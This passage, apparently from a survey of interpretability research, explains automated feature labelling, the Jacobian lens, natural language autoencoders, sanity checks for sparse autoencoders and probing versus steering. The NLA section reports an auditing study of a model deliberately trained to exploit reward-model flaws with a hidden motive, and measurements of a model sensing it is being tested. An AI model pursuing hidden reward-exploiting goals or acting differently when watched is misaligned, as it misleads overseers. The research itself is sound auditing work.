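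3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the label is "French nouns" and the predictions for four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 7. If the actual activations are 0, 9, 1 and 6, the label's score is the correlation between the two lists, 0.98. Most real labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had one that scored 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the neuron has no short description, or that GPT-4 is bad at predicting numbers.

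Predicting a number for every token also takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced a test that needs less, called *detection scoring*. A language model gets the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out those that should activate the latent. In a variant called *fuzzing*, it gets passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens.

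Detection scores depend on which non-activating passages are used, just as a probe's score depends on its negative examples. If those passages are random and mostly English, the explanation "European languages" will score about as well as "French" for a latent that fires only on French.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing the long-term goal of decomposing models into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has since shifted its focus to research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Two of the methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 produce words directly from an activation, so researchers don't need to label a dictionary of latents.

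Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, as a correction to the logit lens. Suppose a researcher raises one number in a layer-20 activation by a tiny amount and lets the model run on. Every number in the final layer changes slightly. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of all these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of numbers. The team averages it over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on the same token position $t$ and every later position $t'$:

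$$J_\ell=\Big\langle\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big\rangle, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and the angle brackets denote the average. This ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the activation pushes the model toward producing each token, now or later. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that particular prompt. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

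An older alternative, the *tuned lens*, also fits a linear map at each layer, but trains the map to match the model's final predictions. The map therefore learns whatever correlates with the output, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the model's answer rather than the intermediate steps.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently computing 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the top tokens in the lens went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. None of these tokens appeared in the model's output.

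To test whether the directions behind such readings affect the model's answers, the team asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the lens direction for the model's choice, say soccer, with the direction for another item, say rugby. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They also built a concept vector for each item in the usual way, by subtracting average activations, and split it into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping that part worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

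So the lens finds the part of a representation that the model can put into words, but misses most of the representation. The model can also use a feature that doesn't appear in the lens. When the team asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top tokens. The word appeared there only when the team asked for the part of speech.

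The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they show the next output token instead. Barez and colleagues estimate that the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 38–92% of the model's depth. A mathematical analysis in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the readings mainly reflect a few concepts likely to come up soon in the text.

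*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, replicated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It also describes a feature nobody was looking for. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). These appeared in the lens after lines of English that could be prose or verse, such as "the drummer boy marched in line", shortly before tokens for "song" or "poem". Steering against them made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading, although these results are preliminary. The review rates the lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for confirming them.

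*J-Lens* reports another failed replication, a small test on GPT-2 in which the logit lens ranked the right answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference, and in Anthropic's tests ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models on which the method succeeded, and may do less of the intermediate reasoning that the J-lens is good at finding.

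Researchers have already revised the lens twice. *R-lens* changes how errors propagate when computing the Jacobian, which gives clearer readings in early layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the *J++ lens*, which adopts that change and adds two more. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, even though some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out tokens that appear spuriously. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as an early report, but in their tests the J++ lens surfaced intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

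### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, has the same aim as an SAE, to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for three Claude models from two modified copies of the model under study:

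- The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description.
- The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and outputs an activation.

Training minimises the average of $\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is its description and AR is the reconstructor. The team reports the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect.

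An untrained copy doesn't work as the verbaliser. It writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model might be representing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm-up, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

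The two models were then trained together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression on the verbaliser's descriptions and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser's reward was higher the closer the reconstruction came to the original, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting into unreadable text. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

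The method has found causes that no one had thought to test for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led the team to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They found such examples in the data.

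They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes to related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

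A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of its dozens of quirks was adding chocolate to recipes, because it had learned that reward models prefer this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind these quirks. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. SAEs trained on the same generic text revealed individual quirks, for example through a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive.

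However, the team made the verbaliser from the misaligned model, so the verbaliser started with the same hidden knowledge. Its descriptions may come partly from that knowledge and not only from the activation. This matters less to an auditor, who wants to find the secret whichever source it comes from, than to a researcher studying what one activation encodes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation holds. The verbaliser also makes things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also true more often than those that appeared once. The team therefore reads the descriptions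 for repeated themes and checks them by other means. These error rates cover only claims about the input text, because there is no known answer against which to check claims about what the model was "thinking".

The team checked one such claim, that the model suspects it is being tested, by seeing whether the readings moved in the expected direction. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response if the description of any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Steering the model towards or away from awareness changed the figure as expected, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it. The figures can be used to compare sets of prompts, but they are not probabilities, because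 sampling more tokens would raise them.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so it is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens needs only a matrix multiplication, and according to the outside review, it is comparable to NLAs in some auditing tasks and worse in others.

### Agents that search for features and revise their labels

The remaining problem is scale. An SAE may have thousands of latents at every layer, and most automatic labels come from a single reading of the top passages. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present InterpAgent, in which one language-model agent looks for interesting latents and another tests and rewrites their labels. They tried it mainly on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

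The search agent starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It assembles groups of prompts, records every latent's activation on each prompt and looks for latents that are more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for the large number of comparisons and discards differences too small to matter. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. The remaining latents were significantly more active on prompts from their own category than on random controls, for all five language families tested and for code, mathematics and harmful content. Random controls are an easy comparison, though. The user also still has to name a subject, so the search is open-ended only about which latents it will find within that subject.

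The labelling agent starts with one latent and an initial label. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent if the label is right, and 12 closely matched prompts that should not. It runs them all through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. Then it looks at where the label did worst, proposes revisions and tests them.

One latent was originally labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Matched prompts revealed that the text was in informal French, which the label had omitted. All four revised labels included the French and ranked above the original. For another latent, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" still ranked close together after several rounds, so the agent flagged the latent as polysemantic instead of choosing one.

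Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also counted how often a revised label came first in the ranking:

| Model writing the labels | Latents | Revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each original label was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. Two of the models are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. Comparing each original with a single final revision, on prompts not used to choose that revision, would show more clearly whether the revisions help.

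## How can one tell whether a discovered feature is real?

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires on French text, and a language model has labelled it "French". A researcher who calls this feature real may be making several different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Does the label fit the activations? Detection scoring and similar tests check whether the label predicts where the latent fires.
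- Does the dictionary reconstruct the activations? The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained.
- Does the model use the feature? Only an intervention can show this.
- Would a meaningless dictionary score as well? To find out, researchers run the same tests on a dictionary, or a model, that they have deliberately made random.

### Random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs of four common designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible.

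In one version of the test, some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all of those were among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, recovered 43%.

In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which shares the same budget across a whole batch of activations, explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions can approximate the same activation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

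The team next trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three partly random baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).
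- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

| Test | Trained SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Sparse probing can measure how well a single latent classifies text by properties such as sentiment or language. Causal editing copies latents from one city to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

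The best baseline differs from row to row, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for probing but only about 0.55 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 for probing and 0.73 for editing.

The editing score is also hard to interpret on its own, because it averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but still scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the matching trained SAE.

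### Random models

One can also train an SAE on a randomised model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

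Label scores were close to chance on the control but much higher on the random models, and at the larger model sizes they were similar to the scores for trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires on "lion", and "lion" is an accurate label for that latent.

The latents from trained and random models did differ in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models most latents were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. A high label score can therefore be correct but uninformative about what the model learned, because the latent may just reflect the text.

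### Unreliable benchmarks

These comparisons are only as reliable as the tests they use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, and first measures how much retesting the same SAE with a different random seed changes its score. For probing with a single latent, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap in the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues was 0.03, but they averaged over three training runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable.

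Two of the benchmarks did much worse:

- *Spurious correlation removal* trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how far the bias falls.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* ablates the latents most important to one class, such as a profession, and checks that the probe for that class suffers more than the probes for other classes.

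When these tests ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained longer. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for synthetic data with known features. On spurious correlation removal, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the test's standard setting of ten latents. Chanin recommends dropping both benchmarks.

The most reliable test, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, still had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, and on several benchmarks a different variant scored best for each seed. Trained SAEs and random baselines may therefore score nearly the same partly because the tests are not sensitive enough. This is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that current benchmarks cannot certify an SAE's features.

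### SAEs that disagree with each other

If an SAE recovered the model's own list of features, retraining it from a different random start should give the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs and counting a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%.

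Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87. The most similar latent in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. So a good label doesn't show that a second SAE would find the same latent, and any single SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. The higher figure may be due to the different model, smaller dictionary and looser definition of a match. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

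Masking some of the stable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable latents. The team masked more of the unstable latents to make up for their firing less often. Labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Taken together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Each SAE seems to divide this region along its own arbitrary directions. For these latents, the region is therefore more likely to be real than any single direction in it.

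The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent from a smaller SAE. For example, latents for French nouns, French legal text and French recipes might replace a single latent for French. There is no obviously correct size. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries do not seem to settle on one set of finest-grained features. They also cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the latents of the first, broke them down into more specific parts.

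*Absorption* is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" latent can stop the first from firing on "lion", although both apply. As in the earlier example of French nouns, the penalty on the latents' total strength is lower for one combined latent than for two separate ones, so the "lion" latent can also include the direction for "starts with L".

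The first latent then fires on "lamp" and "lemon" but not on "lion". The label "starts with L" would still do well on a random sample of passages, because few of them would contain "lion". But anyone using the latent to detect words that start with L would miss "lion" every time. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the existing test for it was designed for a different part of the model.

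A latent can also become inactive when a text's wording changes but its meaning does not. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Raising the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase from 65% to 50%. Common latents were much more stable.

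Rare latents tend to be only just above the activation cutoff, so a small change in wording can drop them below it. Some of these losses are legitimate, since a latent for a particular spelling should switch off when the spelling changes. But if the label describes a meaning, losing the latent in half of all paraphrases is a serious problem.

### When patching misleads

Interventions avoid many of these problems because they test what the model does. But even a successful intervention can lead researchers to the wrong explanation. Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole activation, while researchers looking for a feature often patch only along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along one direction can change the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

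Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Now run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in the activation for 5, which is (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. This direction ignores the third value altogether. The patch adds

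$$\big[v\cdot(4,0,4)\big]\,v=(2,2,0)$$

which makes the hidden values (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By the usual standard the patch is a complete success, and one would conclude that $v$ carries the input. In fact the patch used the variation in the first value, which does nothing, to switch on the second, which is normally off.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. When a prompt mentions Mary and John and then ends as John is handing something to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". To do so, it encodes which name came first. The team trained a direction in one MLP block to carry this information. Patching along that direction cut the model's preference for the right name, measured by the logit difference, by 47%. Patching the whole block didn't reduce the preference, which strongly suggests that the 47% result is misleading.

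Removing the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores reduced the effect to 14%. In the same check on a direction in the residual stream, where the information does travel, the effect fell only from 141% to 128%. A value over 100% means that the patch reversed the model's preference on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the check fails on the toy network, because it rejects even the third hidden value, which carries the signal. When they remove the part that has no effect, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

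However, the part of the direction that remains after that calculation is shorter than length one, and patching along a direction requires length one. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are better. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 47% shift still matters, since three components with that much influence would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction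 may have learned only to produce that one answer.

The two groups' measurements of GPT-2 largely agree. Both found that patching the residual stream changed the answer at least 70% of the time, while patching the MLP direction changed it about 4% of the time. They disagree mainly about what to call the MLP result. Either way, if patching a direction changes the answer but patching its whole component does not, the result is poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

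### Which features steer

Two features can fire on the same text and promote the same words, yet differ in their effect on the model's answer. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic describe two features for "green" from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fired when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

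The team found the difference by checking which later features each of the two features fed into. The one that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the team asked the model for the code for green and suppressed this second feature, it gave the code for blue.

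They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one steered the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it averaged 0.457 when given only the top-activating text. Adding the words that each feature promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding the later features instead improved the score to 0.381. With all of this evidence, it scored 0.355. These preliminary results from a small sample suggest that the usual evidence for a label barely helps predict what a feature will do.

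A model may use a feature even if the feature steers badly. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied tasks in which Gemma 2 2B had to apply a rule given in the prompt. In one task, ablating nine latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine random latents that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 94% on average. The model clearly depended on the first nine, but of the 239 latents selected for such tasks, only three changed the output in a consistent direction across prompts. The effect of a latent that helps the model copy a word, for example, has to depend on the word.

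### The case for SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs", and some of their results support SAEs. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The best baseline in their table left about 40% more of the variance unexplained than the trained SAE.

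The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, so training can move it a long way toward that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3. With that limit, the baseline scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. Learned directions therefore seem to help, but less than one might have hoped.

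SAEs can also be defended against the other negative results. Latents that appear in nearly every SAE carry most of the useful information, and the rest cover a region that is reproducible. Trained models yield more abstract latents than random models do. Hoang and colleagues used SAEs to find nine latents, in a dictionary of about 65,000, that a task depended on. An auditor who wants ideas about what a model is doing can use such latents even if another SAE would have divided up the activation space differently. Paulo and Belrose themselves regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up that space, not as a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

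This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't support the more ambitious hope of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. An SAE that misses most rare features, and finds different ones each time it is trained, can't show that a feature is absent.

### Checks for a claim

Suppose, then, that a researcher wants to claim that a latent represents French and that the model uses it. These checks would make the claim much more convincing:

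1. Score the label on new text, with Spanish and Italian among the negatives. Look for French passages on which the latent is silent, which could reveal absorption, and paraphrase some of the passages on which it fires.
2. Train the SAE again from several seeds and with a different dictionary size. If the latent disappears, check whether a group of latents in the new SAE covers the same direction.
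3. Run the same tests on the three frozen baselines, trained on the same data, and on an SAE for a randomly initialised copy of the model. Compare the results one test at a time, and ignore differences smaller than the test's own noise.
4. Ablate the latent and see whether predictions on French text get worse. Compare the damage with that from ablating random latents that fire about as often and as strongly.
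5. If the evidence comes from patching along a trained direction, use examples that played no part in the training. Patch the whole component as well, and repeat the patch without the part of the direction that later layers ignore.
6. Before claiming that the latent controls whether the model writes French, steer with it in many different contexts.

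## When does a targeted study serve better than an open-ended one?

A targeted study is usually the better choice when researchers can name the feature and collect examples of it. It takes fewer resources and has generally been more accurate in the comparisons published so far. An open-ended study is worth the extra resources when nobody can name the feature, for example when a model misbehaves and no one knows why.

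### What each study needs, and how it goes wrong

A targeted study needs a guess about what to look for and some labelled examples. About a hundred examples can be enough for a difference of means, and one of the most useful steering vectors described below came from a single pair of prompts. An open-ended study needs neither at the start, but someone has to train a dictionary on a very large number of activations and then work out what its latents mean. Other researchers can reuse the dictionary afterwards. Most of the comparisons below use Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models.

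Researchers running a targeted study tend to find what they were looking for, because a probe will use anything that separates the two classes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single latent that fires mainly on punctuation scored an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A team looking for a feature that represents AI-written text could easily have mistaken this latent for one.

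The typical mistake in an open-ended study is to misinterpret whatever turns up. In the same paper, a latent picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone browsing the labels for a feature about Italy would have missed it.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help with detection. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples than one that uses thousands of raw activations, and noise should affect it less. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page.

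They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and saved the last token's activation at layer 20. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

The comparison simulates someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The team measured how well the chosen method did on test data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average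 improvement in any of these harder conditions.

On the eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. The earlier probes used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. Probes like these beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. When the baseline also used every token, the figure fell from 19.6% to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from comparing the probes with a baseline that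 read only the last token.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar disappointment with detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable latents would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that this was largely false. The two results are not fully independent, since three of the five people who wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also worked on the Google DeepMind post.

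### Detecting and steering concepts

At Stanford, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on steering as well as detection in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts per task from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and assembled 144 training examples for each concept, half of which expressed it. The detection test also included difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense. For the concept of a riverbank, such an example might be a text about savings banks.

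For steering, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

An answer scored 2, 2 and 1 gets a total of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A push strong enough to ruin the answer therefore scores zero, however often the concept appears.

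Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than the difference of means on both detection and steering.

Part of this gap was due to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran Gemma 2 on the posts and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They discarded latents unlikely to affect the output and tuned the steering strength separately for each of the rest. SAE steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. They add that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

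This result supports SAE directions more than the open-ended way of finding them. The dictionary contained good latents, but researchers needed labelled data to pick them out, and a team with labelled data can already run a targeted study.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. The researcher supplies the concept in detection and steering, but in other work the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. For example, someone who wants to know what makes people click on a news headline can't train a probe for it, because they don't know what to label. They can train an SAE on representations of headlines and check which latents predict clicks. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, which was "unknown" only in the sense that nobody knew beforehand that it was the answer.

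Peng and colleagues also explain why we should expect SAEs to do worse at detection. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information the activation lacks, and because reconstruction is imperfect, they generally contain less. With very few examples, a good summary can still be easier to learn from than the original, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs under that condition and found no benefit.

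One of Kantamneni and colleagues' own findings gives the argument some support. They found an SAE latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. When the team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. The team later found the same errors with logistic regression and concluded that SAEs had no special advantage. But the SAE latent had led them to look for the errors in the first place. A fairer test of discovery would give each tool to people who don't yet know what there is to find.

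Auditing exercises, in which investigators try to uncover a goal trained into a model, come close to this. In the exercise described earlier, AI agents found the hidden motive more often with a natural language autoencoder than with other tools, including SAEs, though the agents still usually failed. This result supports open-ended methods in general more than it supports SAEs.

SAEs have a better record with smaller discoveries. Google DeepMind describes a project on hallucination in which researchers happened to find latents that seemed to fire only on names the model knew facts about. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers about unfamiliar names, or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. The idea came from an open-ended method, and a targeted experiment confirmed it. A companion post from Google DeepMind mentions a study that ran open models on answers from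 several commercial models, compared the SAE latents, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious.

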